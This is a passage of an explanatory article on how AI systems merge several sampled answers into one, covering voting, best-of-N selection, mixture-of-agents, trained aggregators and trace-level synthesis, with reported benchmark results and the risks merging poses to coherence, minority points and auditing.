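# Merging several AI answers into one: methods, and the risks to coherence, dissent and auditing

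## What is the difference between merging answers and choosing one?

A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, usually gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Many AI systems collect several complete answers, called drafts or candidates, and reduce them to the single answer that the user sees. Choosing, or selection, means returning one of the drafts unchanged. Merging, which some papers call synthesis or fusion, means having a model, called the aggregator, read the drafts and write a new answer, which may match none of them.

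### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how often the draws depart from the most likely token. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives the standard account. A setting below one favors the likeliest tokens even more strongly, a setting above one gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at zero the system takes the top token every time. A token with probability p at temperature 1 gets the weight p^(1/T) at temperature T, and the system then rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, these become about 94% and 6% at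 temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Models that write a reasoning trace first make many such draws before the answer starts. The effect on wording is easy to measure. In one demonstration in *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, the same prompt produced 456 words at temperature 0 and 382 at temperature 2, and lexical diversity (roughly, the share of words that are not repeats) rose from 48% to 61%.

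Answers can vary even at temperature zero, which should in theory make them identical. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the engineer Horace He ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts varied because of the load on the server. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which can slightly change the sum. Once the routines no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates intentional randomness, which comes from sampling, from implementation randomness, which comes from the system that runs the model.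 Users can't always turn off even the intentional kind, because some of the commercial services that Foster looked at don't accept a temperature setting.

Drawing several drafts raises the chance that at least one is correct. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent, five attempts will include at least one correct answer 99% of the time. But something still has to pick out a correct draft, and the attempts are often far from independent. They can reach the same verdict even when every sentence differs. Foster had models play a two-option game in which the best strategy is to mix the options unpredictably. In one role, when Google's Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it picked the same option in all 40 replies for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt.

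One way to get more varied drafts is to ask several models. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) took one draft from each of five models at temperature 0.3 to make training data. To answer questions, they drew five drafts from a single model at temperature 0.7.

### Vote, choose or merge

Take the question "Who made the first confirmed ascent of Mount Everest, and when?" and three invented drafts:

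- "Edmund Hillary, in 1953."
- "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, in 1952."
- "John Hunt, on May 29, 1953."

The right answer is Hillary and Tenzing, on May 29, 1953. Hunt led the expedition but did not reach the top.

A majority vote counts final answers. It works well for the year, where two drafts have 1953, one has 1952, and the vote returns 1953. It fails for the climbers, because a program that compares strings of text finds three different answers and no majority, although two of the drafts name Hillary. The voting rule in Farmanfarmaian's *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a study of merging on competition mathematics, has the same weakness, since two equivalent answers in different notation split the vote. Voting suits questions whose answers have a short standard form and is of little use for essays, where no two drafts will match.

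A chooser scores each draft and returns the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N, where N is the number of drafts. A good scorer picks "Edmund Hillary, in 1953", the only draft with nothing false. One that favors detail might pick the draft that names both climbers but gives the wrong year. Either way, the user gets the chosen draft unchanged, including any gaps or errors.

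An aggregator reads all three drafts and writes a new answer. It may produce "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, on May 29, 1953", which is true and fuller than any draft. But it could also produce "John Hunt, in 1952", which is entirely wrong even though every draft got something right.

Most questions people ask a chatbot have longer answers than this, and merging those answers looks more like editing. Khairi and colleagues give an example in which four models answer whether a comedian's use of audience interaction can improve their delivery and stage presence. All four open with a yes and then give overlapping but different reasons. The merged answer keeps the yes and sorts the reasons under new headings. Its first point, on timing and reactivity, follows Gemma 3's draft, and its second, on natural rhythm, follows Qwen3's.

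The formal difference is small on paper. Write x for the prompt, Y for the pool of drafts and S for the scoring function. Choosing returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in Y} S(y, x),$$

the member of the pool with the highest score. Voting fits the same pattern if a draft's score is the number of drafts that share its final answer. Merging returns

$$y^* = F(x, Y),$$

where F is the aggregator. Khairi and colleagues add the condition that the merged answer lies outside the pool, but they also point out that the aggregator remains free to copy one draft in full, so the safer reading is that the answer *need not* be in the pool.

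This limits choosing in two ways. Let Q(y) be the true quality of an answer y, however one defines it. First, a chosen answer is a member of Y, so its quality can't be higher than the best draft's or lower than the worst's, and if every draft is wrong, the chosen answer will be wrong too. Second, a chooser maximizes S, which is only a proxy for Q, so it will often miss the best draft even when a good one exists.

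Unlike a chosen answer, a merged answer can be better than the best draft or worse than the worst. Farmanfarmaian's experiment produced correct merged answers to problems on which all four drafts were wrong, and wrong merged answers to problems on which two or more drafts were right. The correct ones don't prove that the aggregator combined good fragments. Farmanfarmaian uses the toy question 6 × 7 to distinguish three routes to a correct answer. The aggregator may copy 42 from a draft, assemble it from sound steps in drafts that went wrong elsewhere, or ignore the drafts and do the multiplication itself. The final answer looks the same in each case. Merging always gives a model one more attempt at the question, so some of its successes may not depend on the drafts at all.

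### The yardsticks: judges, win rates and oracles

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem. For open-ended questions, researchers mostly rely on a large language model (LLM) judge, which scores answers or picks the better of two. LLM judges are cheap and fast, but they have biases that have little to do with quality.

A judge comparing two answers may favor one because of its position, whether first or second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the effect at up to 10–15 percentage points. It recommends judging every pair in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts disagree.

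Length also affects judges' choices. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges favored the longer answer, and only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter. A merged answer that gathers points from five drafts can easily be longer than any of them, and a judge that favors longer answers may reward it for that alone.

A judge may also favor its own writing, or that of models from the same developer. Those answers may simply be better, though, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that used questions with checkable answers to distinguish bias from a justified preference. In *Judging the Judges*, preferences between model families varied from judge to judge, and judges did not consistently favor their own family. A careful experiment on merging still avoids using the aggregator, or a closely related model, as the judge. Khairi and colleagues, for example, merged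 answers with Cohere's Command A and judged the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests nine biases, including a less familiar one called "fallacy oversight", where a judge overlooks logical errors in the steps and attends only to whether the conclusion is right. Such a judge could give good marks to a merged answer that reaches the right conclusion through faulty reasoning.

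Researchers usually report a judge's verdicts as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one system's answer to that of a fixed rival. If a system wins 40 of 100 comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its win rate against that model is 40%. Interpreting a win rate requires knowing the rival, because a high rate may show only that the rival was poor, while 40% against a very strong model can be a good result. Two methods' win rates are therefore comparable when the rival, questions and judge are the same.

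Another yardstick is the oracle, an imaginary chooser that always picks the best draft in the pool. Researchers can compute its score only when they have reference answers, which a working system would lack. In mathematics, the oracle scores one if any draft is correct and zero otherwise. For translation, Khairi and colleagues scored each draft using a human reference translation and took the highest score.

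The oracle matters because a comparison with best-of-N alone is ambiguous. Merging may beat best-of-N because the merged text is very good, or because the scorer kept picking the wrong draft, in which case a better scorer would close the gap. If merging also beats the oracle, no scorer could have closed the gap, because no draft in the pool was as good as the merged answer, at least by the measure in use.

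### Where systems merge, and what could go wrong

By 2026 merging had moved from research papers into products. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, offers *Fusion*, which sends a prompt to a panel of models that work in parallel with web search. A judge model then identifies where the responses agree, where they conflict, which points only some of them cover and what they all missed, and it bases the final answer on that analysis. The customer pays for every underlying call. The search company Perplexity offers a similar mode, Model Council. According to the technology news site CIOL, it sends a query to three models at once, and a separate synthesizer model resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that marks where the three diverged.

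Microsoft was more cautious with the research agent in its Copilot assistant. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reported on March 30 that the agent would gain a feature for comparing models side by side. Microsoft says a GPT model and a Claude model each research the same question, and the user gets both reports in full, plus a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each one adds. Only the summary is merged, and users who doubt it can check the original reports.

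The third use of merging is to produce training data, which readers never see directly. Developers train new models partly on text that other models wrote, and that text can include merged answers. Khairi and colleagues translated 10,000 English prompts into nine other languages, merged five models' answers to each prompt, and trained another model on the merged answers.

Merging raises three worries in all of these settings. One is that the merged answer may be incoherent. Even if each draft is consistent, an answer that takes a premise from one and a conclusion from another may not be. If the drafts disagree about whether an act is morally permissible, the merged answer could assert both that it is and that it isn't. It could also hedge, which here means weakening or withholding a verdict that the drafts gave, without any new ground for doubt. For example, "Hillary, possibly with others,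 in the early 1950s" contradicts none of the three Everest drafts but is less useful than the first.

Merging can also lose points that only one draft contains. In the Everest example, Tenzing's name and the exact day each appeared in only one draft. An aggregator that treats agreement as a sign of truth would drop both, leaving "Edmund Hillary, in 1953". Keeping every such point is no solution, because that would also keep John Hunt, whose name appeared in only one draft too. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report that when they blended several models' answers, only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model survived.

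Merging also makes an answer harder to audit. An auditor can check that a chosen answer matches its stored draft, and any reasoning trace stored with that draft belongs to the answer the user received. The merged answer "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, on May 29, 1953" matches no draft. To trace it, the auditor needs its provenance, a record of which draft supplied each part and how the aggregator altered it, but an aggregator that only writes an answer leaves no such record.

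## How do the merging methods work?

Merging grew out of voting, and the main methods differ in how much they rewrite. They range from a program that counts final answers and writes nothing to a model that reads everything several attempts produced, including their working, and may overrule all of them. The methods below are ordered from least to most rewriting, which is nearly the order in which researchers published them.

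### Self-consistency counts final answers

By 2022, researchers knew that models do better on word problems when they write out their steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The usual practice was to take the most likely token at every step and accept the one answer that came out. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a vote over many attempts instead. Self-consistency has three steps:

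1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning.
2. Sample many attempts at the same question.
3. Extract the final answer from each attempt, discard the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

Suppose a shop sells pens at $3 each or $10 for a pack of four, and the question is the lowest price for exactly eleven pens or more. Five invented samples might look like this:

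| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two packs cost $20 and three single pens cost $9 | $29 |
| 2 | Three packs are enough, with one pen to spare | $30 |
| 3 | Eleven single pens cost $33, and each of two packs saves $2 | $29 |
| 4 | Eleven pens at $3 each | $33 |
| 5 | Two packs and three singles ($29) beat three packs ($30) | $29 |

Three samples end in $29, so the vote returns $29, which is right. If a₁ to aₘ are the final answers of m samples, the winner is

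$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the term inside the sum is one if sample i gave the answer a, and zero otherwise. The reasoning doesn't appear in the formula at all.

In the example, the correct samples reach the same number through different reasoning, while the two wrong ones make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that this pattern is general, and their results fit the hypothesis. With 40 samples per question, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that sample, adjusted for length. This gave PaLM 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and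 wrong attempts.

The vote fails when the samples share a mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this "confabulation consensus" and models it as a hidden bias that, when active, pushes many samples towards the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time. With five independent samples, the majority is right about 68% of the time, and more samples would raise that further. If instead a shared bias makes every sample wrong on the same 40% of questions and right on the rest, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single sample, however many samples are counted.

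Later voting rules are meant to correct for this without using the reasoning behind the answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two rules that account for differences between models and correlations between their answers, whereas a plain vote treats every answer alike.

### Universal self-consistency lets a model do the comparing

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) extends voting to essays and summaries by replacing the counting program with a language model. The model reads all the drafts in full in one prompt and selects the most consistent one, which the system returns unchanged, so the method still chooses a draft rather than combining several.

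The method doesn't require any two drafts to match. In one of the paper's examples, the question asked for a list of names or things, and every draft gave a different one. The model picked the list whose items appeared most often in the others. The same criterion would favor "Edmund Hillary, in 1953" among the three Everest drafts, because it shares its climber with one of the other drafts and its year with the other.

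Chen and colleagues mostly used eight drafts. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with this method and 90.4% with an ordinary vote, so dropping the counting program barely lowered the score. An ordinary vote was impossible on TruthfulQA, whose open-ended questions invite false answers. An automatic rater marked 67.7% of the method's answers there as truthful, compared with 62.1% for a single answer. Shuffling the drafts hardly changed the scores.

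The method handles large numbers of drafts less well than a vote does. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of drafts to 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell and the model's selections matched the majority answer less often. They attribute this to long prompts and to language models' imperfect counting.

They also found that other criteria can work better than consistency. When they had the model pick the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, a standard measure of word overlap with an expert's summary rose from 40.2 to 42.4. Choosing the most consistent draft counts against drafts with a lot of unusual content, some of which may be worth having in a long summary.

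### LLM-Blender ranks the drafts, then rewrites the best three

In *LLM-BLENDER*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) tried to overcome the limits of choosing one answer by adding a second model that writes a new one. They started with 11 open models, none of which was reliably the best. Vicuna ranked first most often, but on only 21% of 5,000 instructions.

The first component, PairRanker, is a model with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It reads the prompt with two drafts side by side and estimates which is better and by how much. Jiang and colleagues compared drafts in pairs because scoring each one alone can miss small differences between competent answers. Eleven drafts make 55 pairs, and the system runs each pair in both orders, since the order can affect the result. That fills a table M, in which the entry for drafts i and j is the ranker's confidence that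 i is better than j. The score of draft i is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (M_{ij} - M_{ji}),$$

its total margin over all its rivals. A cheaper version keeps a current favorite and compares it with each remaining draft in turn, which takes only ten comparisons.

The second component, GenFuser, receives the prompt and only the three top-scoring drafts of the eleven, and writes a new answer. Jiang and colleagues made it by training Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, to produce the reference answer that came with each training prompt.

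ChatGPT ranked the competing answers to each test prompt. The best single model, Open Assistant, had an average rank of 3.90, where lower is better. PairRanker's choices averaged 3.20 and GenFuser's merged answers 3.01. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among the answers, and merging them added a smaller gain. Merging looks better in direct comparisons with Vicuna, where the merged answer was at least as good as Vicuna's on 71% of prompts and PairRanker's choice on 55%.

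The second gain may partly reflect GenFuser's style. ChatGPT saw the reference answer while it compared the candidates, and GenFuser had learned to write like the reference answers, more than 90% of which came from ChatGPT or GPT-4.

### Mixture-of-agents merges in layers

GenFuser needed its own training. A year later, general-purpose models could merge drafts from instructions alone, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, built a method on that ability. They call the models that write drafts proposers. The standard version has six proposers and three layers:

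1. Six different open models answer the prompt independently.
2. The same six models each read all six answers and write a new one.
3. One model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, reads the six new answers and writes the final answer.

This adds up to 13 model calls for one reply, and the user can't see the first word until the last layer begins.

Models in the second and third layers merge responses by following an instruction called the aggregate-and-synthesize prompt. It instructs the model to evaluate the responses critically because some may be biased or wrong. It also requires a refined, accurate and comprehensive response that "should not simply replicate the given answers". That wording pushes the model to rewrite even when one draft is already good. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) adapted the prompt for problems with a definite answer and added explicit permission to agree with one of the responses.

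The passage from one layer to the next is a recursion. Write x₁ for the user's prompt and A with the subscripts i and j for model j in layer i. Then

$$y_i = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n} [A_{i,j}(x_i)] + x_1, \qquad x_{i+1} = y_i.$$

The circled plus means placing the n outputs of a layer inside the aggregate-and-synthesize prompt, and the ordinary plus means joining texts. Every layer therefore receives the user's original prompt and the answers from the layer directly before it, but no earlier answers. If all six models in layer 2 omit a fact that one draft in layer 1 contained, the final aggregator can supply that fact only from its own knowledge.

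The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 version. Mixture-of-agents had a length-corrected win rate of 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and 51.3% for WizardLM, the strongest of the six proposers. On a separate test that scored individual qualities, its answers were slightly more verbose than those of the aggregator alone.

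Wang and colleagues tested whether the aggregator was just picking the best draft by giving the same Qwen model the same drafts and telling it to choose one. The merged answers had a clearly higher win rate. Keeping the model and drafts fixed makes this comparison better than most of its time, but it was slightly uneven because the aggregator could write at length, whereas the prompt for choosing allowed the model to output only the winner's name, without reasoning first. The next section covers the controlled comparison by Khairi and colleagues, whose Fusion-of-N method merges in one step.

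Wang and colleagues also measured how much of each draft's wording reappeared in the merged answer. The overlap tended to be greater for drafts that the judge preferred. In one example, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". The judge gave WizardLM's draft a preference score of 0.99, Qwen's 0.35, and the other four zero. The aggregator took the song's 12 weeks at the top of the US chart from WizardLM's draft, its description as a collaboration from Llama 3's, and much of the rest from Qwen's. The merged answer scored 0.99, the same as the best draft.

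Drafting and merging turned out to be different skills. In a two-layer system where each aggregator merged drafts from the same six models, Qwen1.5-110B reached a win rate of 61.3%, compared with 52.9% for WizardLM and 45.0% for Llama 3. But WizardLM was the best of the six at producing drafts for Qwen to merge.

### Self-MoA drops the mixture

Wang and colleagues tested whether the benefit of mixture-of-agents comes from using different models. With two layers and Qwen as the aggregator, drafts from six different models gave 61.3%, and six drafts from a single model gave 56.7%. They concluded that diversity helps. They didn't name the single model, but it was probably Qwen, because they report the same 56.7% for Qwen as the source of drafts. WizardLM scored 63.8% in that role, higher than the six-model mixture.

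Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied that possibility in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their method, Self-MoA, samples the strongest available model several times and merges the samples with the same aggregate-and-synthesize prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, they drew six drafts from WizardLM at temperature 0.7 and had Qwen merge them. The win rate was 65.7%, against 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of all six models and 53.1% for WizardLM alone. The "self" in the name is a little loose here, because a different model merged the drafts.

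They then ran tests with checkable answers, using three small specialist models, one strongest at general knowledge, one at mathematics and one at code. They tried 13 mixtures of six drafts each. The general model, Qwen2-7B, merged the drafts every time. Merging six drafts from the best specialist for each test beat all 13 mixtures on all three tests. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

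| Test | Best specialist, one answer | Best mixture, merged | Self-MoA, general aggregator | Self-MoA, specialist as aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.16 | 68.90 | 69.01 | 69.01 |
| CRUX (code) | 49.51 | 47.00 | 50.75 | 52.62 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 69.57 | 67.62 | 68.42 | 69.80 |

A weak aggregator can make good drafts worse, though the overall result can obscure this. In mathematics, the specialist scored 69.57% on its own, but accuracy fell to 68.42% when the general model merged its drafts. Even when the specialist merged its own drafts, accuracy rose by only about a quarter of a point.

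Li and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off. Adding different models makes the drafts more diverse, but it usually means adding worse models too. To separate the two effects, they varied the mixtures and the sampling temperature, which gave about 70 combinations per test, and fitted

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma,$$

where t is the accuracy after merging, q is the average accuracy of the models that wrote the drafts, and d is the diversity of the drafts. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set. Six identical drafts would score one, and six with nothing in common would score six. They put q and d on the same scale by dividing each by its standard deviation.

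Quality and diversity both helped, but quality helped more. On the code test, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in diversity. The gap was smallest on the general knowledge test, where the gains were 2.6 points for quality and 1.8 for diversity. The equation accounted for roughly 70% to 77% of the variation in accuracy.

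The advantage of a single model depends on knowing which model to use. Li and colleagues combined the three tests and assumed that the system couldn't tell which test a question came from. The best mixture then averaged 60.04%, compared with 59.69% for six drafts from the model with the best overall average. In another trial, they used two models that were almost equally good on MMLU. Merging three drafts from each gave 70.73%, between the scores for merging six drafts from one model (69.01%) and six from the other (71.27%).

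An aggregator can read only so much text at once, so a sequential version merges a few drafts, then merges the result with the next few. It fills three of its six slots with copies of the current merged answer so that the new drafts don't easily displace it. The sequential version did about as well as merging everything at once. Going from 6 drafts to 30 sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement between the two sides. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) finds that mixtures of equally good models beat Self-MoA when the models fail on different questions. But on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beats using the single best one unless the system has a good way to tell which model suits each question.

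Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, adds the quality of the aggregation step to the account, and derives a threshold at which diversity switches between helping and hurting. A toy calculation shows why there would be one. Suppose six drafts from one strong model average 7 out of 10, and the best of them scores 7.5. Six drafts from different models average 6, but the best scores 8.5. If an aggregator matches the best draft with probability s and an average draft otherwise, its expected score is

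$$7 + 0.5s \quad \text{for the single model}, \qquad 6 + 2.5s \quad \text{for the mixture}.$$

The two are equal at s = 0.5, so the mixture should be the better choice when the aggregator finds the best draft more than half the time. Otherwise, it is safer to use drafts that are all decent. On this account, whether Self-MoA wins depends partly on how well current aggregators pick out the best draft.

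### AggLM trains the aggregator

If so much depends on the aggregator, it makes sense to train it for the job. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *The Majority is not always right*. Their aggregator, AggLM, reads a problem with eight attempted solutions. The researchers tell it that any, all or none of them may be correct, and ask for a final solution that corrects mistakes, fills gaps and combines useful ideas.

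The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was one if the final answer was correct and zero if it wasn't. It didn't favor merging the answers over choosing one or solving the problem afresh, so the model could learn whichever worked.

The training cases came from about 40,000 problems with known answers. For each problem, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 128 solutions, which Zhao and colleagues divided into 16 sets of eight. They called a set hard if its most common answer was wrong, and easy otherwise. The aggregator learns little from easy sets beyond following the majority. It can learn to look for a correct minority from hard sets, but it fails on them so often that it earns few rewards to learn from. The final mixture contained all the hard sets and half as many easy ones.

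AggLM started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model that had written the solutions. Its results on AIME25, the 2025 edition of a difficult American high-school competition, need the other methods beside them:

| Method on AIME25, eight solutions per problem | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One solution, no merging | 35.68 |
| Best-of-N, scored by a 72-billion-parameter model | 40.35 |
| Merging by the untrained model | 44.85 |
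| Majority vote | 45.89 |
| Merging by AggLM | 50.00 |
| Oracle | 61.38 |

Taking a vote by counting answers achieves most of the rise from 35.68% to 50%, with almost no extra computation. The trained aggregator, AggLM, scored about four points higher than the vote, and the untrained one scored slightly lower than the vote. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so four points is little more than one problem. But the result is more believable because AggLM also beat the vote on three other competitions, by between three and five points, and each score averages many repeated attempts.

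AggLM's advantage over the vote was greatest where the drafts disagreed most. When most drafts gave the same answer, the two methods did about equally well. The balance of easy and hard sets in training also mattered. AggLM scored 46.06% on AIME25 when trained on hard sets alone and 46.70% when every easy set was included, both not far above the untrained model. Training the original solver on the same problems raised its single-attempt score only to 37.19%, so the extra mathematical training doesn't explain AggLM's gain.

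AggLM can be right when all eight drafts are wrong. In a published example, the task is to find a + b, where a√b is the area of a region. The drafts' answers included 15, 28 and 508. AggLM calculated the area as 507√3 and correctly answered 510. Zhao and colleagues describe this as combining useful strategies from the drafts, but the excerpt they print reads at least as much like a fresh solution, in which the model computes 510, notes that the drafts' answers differ, raises 508 as an alternative, and returns to 510. It is hard to tell from one example which of Farmanfarmaian's three routes the model took.

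All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the reward is easy to compute. *To aggregate or Not to Aggregate?* tests merging on medical reasoning, social science and web research, because success in mathematics and code may not carry over to other fields.

### Trace-level synthesis reads the working too

AggLM reads the final solutions its drafting model wrote, without the full reasoning that led to them. A single attempt at an AIME25 problem averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the aggregator's whole prompt was limited to about 16,000. *Beyond Consensus* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) argues that leaving out the reasoning discards the most useful material. Its aggregator reads the complete reasoning trace of every draft.

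The difference is clearest when all the drafts agree. Suppose five attempts at the pen problem all give $30, but one trace includes the option of buying two packs and three single pens for $29, which the model dropped because three packs seemed simpler. A vote returns $30, and an aggregator that sees only final answers has no basis for changing it. An aggregator that reads the trace can find the right answer there. Fadnavis and colleagues report that their aggregator does correct unanimous drafts, and that its beneficial changes consistently outnumber its harmful ones. They call this the aggregation paradox, since agreement would normally be the signal to stop.

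Their method has three parts:

1. Reword the question several times without changing its meaning, and have one model answer every version, so that its traces vary.
2. Have the aggregator read all the traces and write a new solution, even if every draft gives the same final answer.
3. Protect the majority's answer with a procedure called anchored refinement, for which they prove a guarantee against making results worse.

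Rewording the questions did not improve a majority vote, because the errors stayed just as correlated. The gain came from correct intermediate steps in traces whose final answers lost the vote. As Li and colleagues also found, one model with varied drafts beat a mixture of different models. The reported scores are 91.1% on 90 AIME problems and 73.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These scores alone don't show how much the merging contributed, since a strong model may do well on both tests in one attempt.

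A direct comparison comes from *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026). It concerns agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools such as web search, and whose traces record every step. The paper's aggregator, AggAgent, reads across the full records of several attempts. With eight attempts by the model GLM-4.7-Flash, and the same model as aggregator, the average scores over a range of tasks were:

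| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.84 |
| Best-of-N | 38.99 |
| Merging from the final solutions | 42.58 |
| Merging from summaries of the attempts | 41.21 |
| Merging by AggAgent, from the full records | 47.90 |
| Oracle | 56.06 |

Reading the full records raised the score by about five points compared with reading the final solutions, and summaries did not work as well as the full records. In some of the paper's examples, AggAgent built a correct answer from attempts that were all wrong. But the oracle still scored much higher than AggAgent, so on many tasks at least one attempt was right and AggAgent failed to use it.

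Several other systems from 2026 help the aggregator sort through long traces. *ReM-MoA* (2026) keeps a memory of traces from earlier layers, each with a score and a reason for the score. Its aggregator receives the best traces as examples to follow, the worst as mistakes to avoid, and some contrasting pairs. *Reasoning Consensus* combines the steps of all the traces into one graph and weights each step by how many traces support it, which is again a form of counting, applied to single steps. The method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* instead removes duplicate reasoning, so that a mistake gains no weight from being common, and then examines the points where the traces diverge.

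### What each method reads and discards

In the table, "discards" refers to material that the method, by design, does not pass to the final step. Any aggregator may also leave out material it receives.

| Method | What it reads | What it discards | Can the output differ from every draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Final answers only | All the reasoning, and every answer that loses the vote | No |
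| Universal self-consistency | All drafts in full | Every draft except the chosen one | No, if the model follows the instruction to select |
| LLM-Blender | All drafts in pairs, then the top three together | Drafts ranked fourth or lower | Yes |
| Mixture-of-agents | The prompt and all answers from the previous layer | Answers from earlier layers | Yes |
| Self-MoA | The prompt and several answers from one model | Nothing from its drafts, but it never consults other models | Yes |
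| AggLM | The problem and eight written-up solutions | The longer reasoning behind each solution | Yes, including when every draft is wrong |
| Trace-level synthesis | Complete reasoning traces and final answers | Nothing by design | Yes, including when the drafts are unanimous |

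## Is a merged answer better than the best single draft?

The two most direct comparisons of merging with choosing disagree. In experiments by Khairi and colleagues, merging usually beat choosing from the same drafts, and on some translations it beat even the oracle. In an experiment by Maryanskyy and two co-authors, choosing beat merging on all 42 tasks, and the merged answers mostly lost to a single answer from one model. Both results can be true because the studies used different aggregators, choosers, judges and competing answers.

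### Fusion-of-N: five drafts, merged or chosen

Khairi and colleagues at Cohere designed Fusion-of-N as a direct replacement for best-of-N. The aggregator receives the user's prompt and all the drafts in random order. It first writes a short comparison of their strengths and weaknesses, then one answer that combines the best parts. The instructions also tell it to discard unsafe drafts and to avoid the weaknesses it has listed, which early trials had shown to be important. The method needs no special training and has one round.

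The main experiment used 498 difficult prompts, each in 11 languages. Two models, Aya Expanse (8 billion parameters) and Command A (111 billion), wrote drafts, five per prompt. For best-of-N, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) picked the top draft. For merging, Command A read the same five drafts and wrote a new answer. GPT-4o then compared each result with an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward model was a respectable baseline, ranking 11th on a public English leaderboard for such models at the time.

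With Command A's drafts, merging had a win rate that averaged 3.8 points higher than choosing a single draft across 11 languages. Merging did better in nine, by as much as 9.6 points in English, and worse in Arabic and Chinese. With Aya's drafts, merging did better in all 11, by an average of 8.0 points.

The larger gain with Aya's drafts may come from Command A's size. Command A is about 14 times as large as Aya, and merging lets it write the final answer, whereas the reward model could only select one of Aya's drafts. The test on Command A's own drafts avoids this size difference because the same model wrote and merged them. Even there, merging gave Command A another attempt at the question, after it could compare the drafts.

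With few drafts, merging also gained more than best-of-N, which picks the best single draft. In a test on four languages, merging two drafts raised the win rate by about six points, while best-of-N needed four drafts for a similar gain. Neither method improved much beyond seven drafts.

The aggregator had to be large. Khairi and colleagues tried Command A and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The smaller models were more useful for scoring drafts than for merging them. Merging improved with size, and switching from the largest Gemma to Command A added 5.5 points to the win rate. Those two models come from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for that gain.

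This test also made the comparison fairer by using the same model, Command A, either to merge the drafts or to score them. It was more useful as an aggregator. But the scorer was at a disadvantage because it rated each draft separately, in whole numbers from 1 to 5, so five competent drafts could easily all get a 4. The aggregator had all five drafts together. A chooser that compared drafts side by side would have been a tougher test for merging, and Maryanskyy's team used one of that kind.

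### Translation and mathematics

The strongest evidence that merging can beat the best draft comes from translation. Khairi and colleagues had Command A translate English texts into ten languages, five times each, and scored the results with XComet-XL, an automatic measure of translation quality. Merging beat best-of-N, which selects one of the drafts, in all ten languages, including by 11.4 points in Korean. In German, Russian and Chinese, it also beat the oracle, the draft with the highest XComet-XL score.

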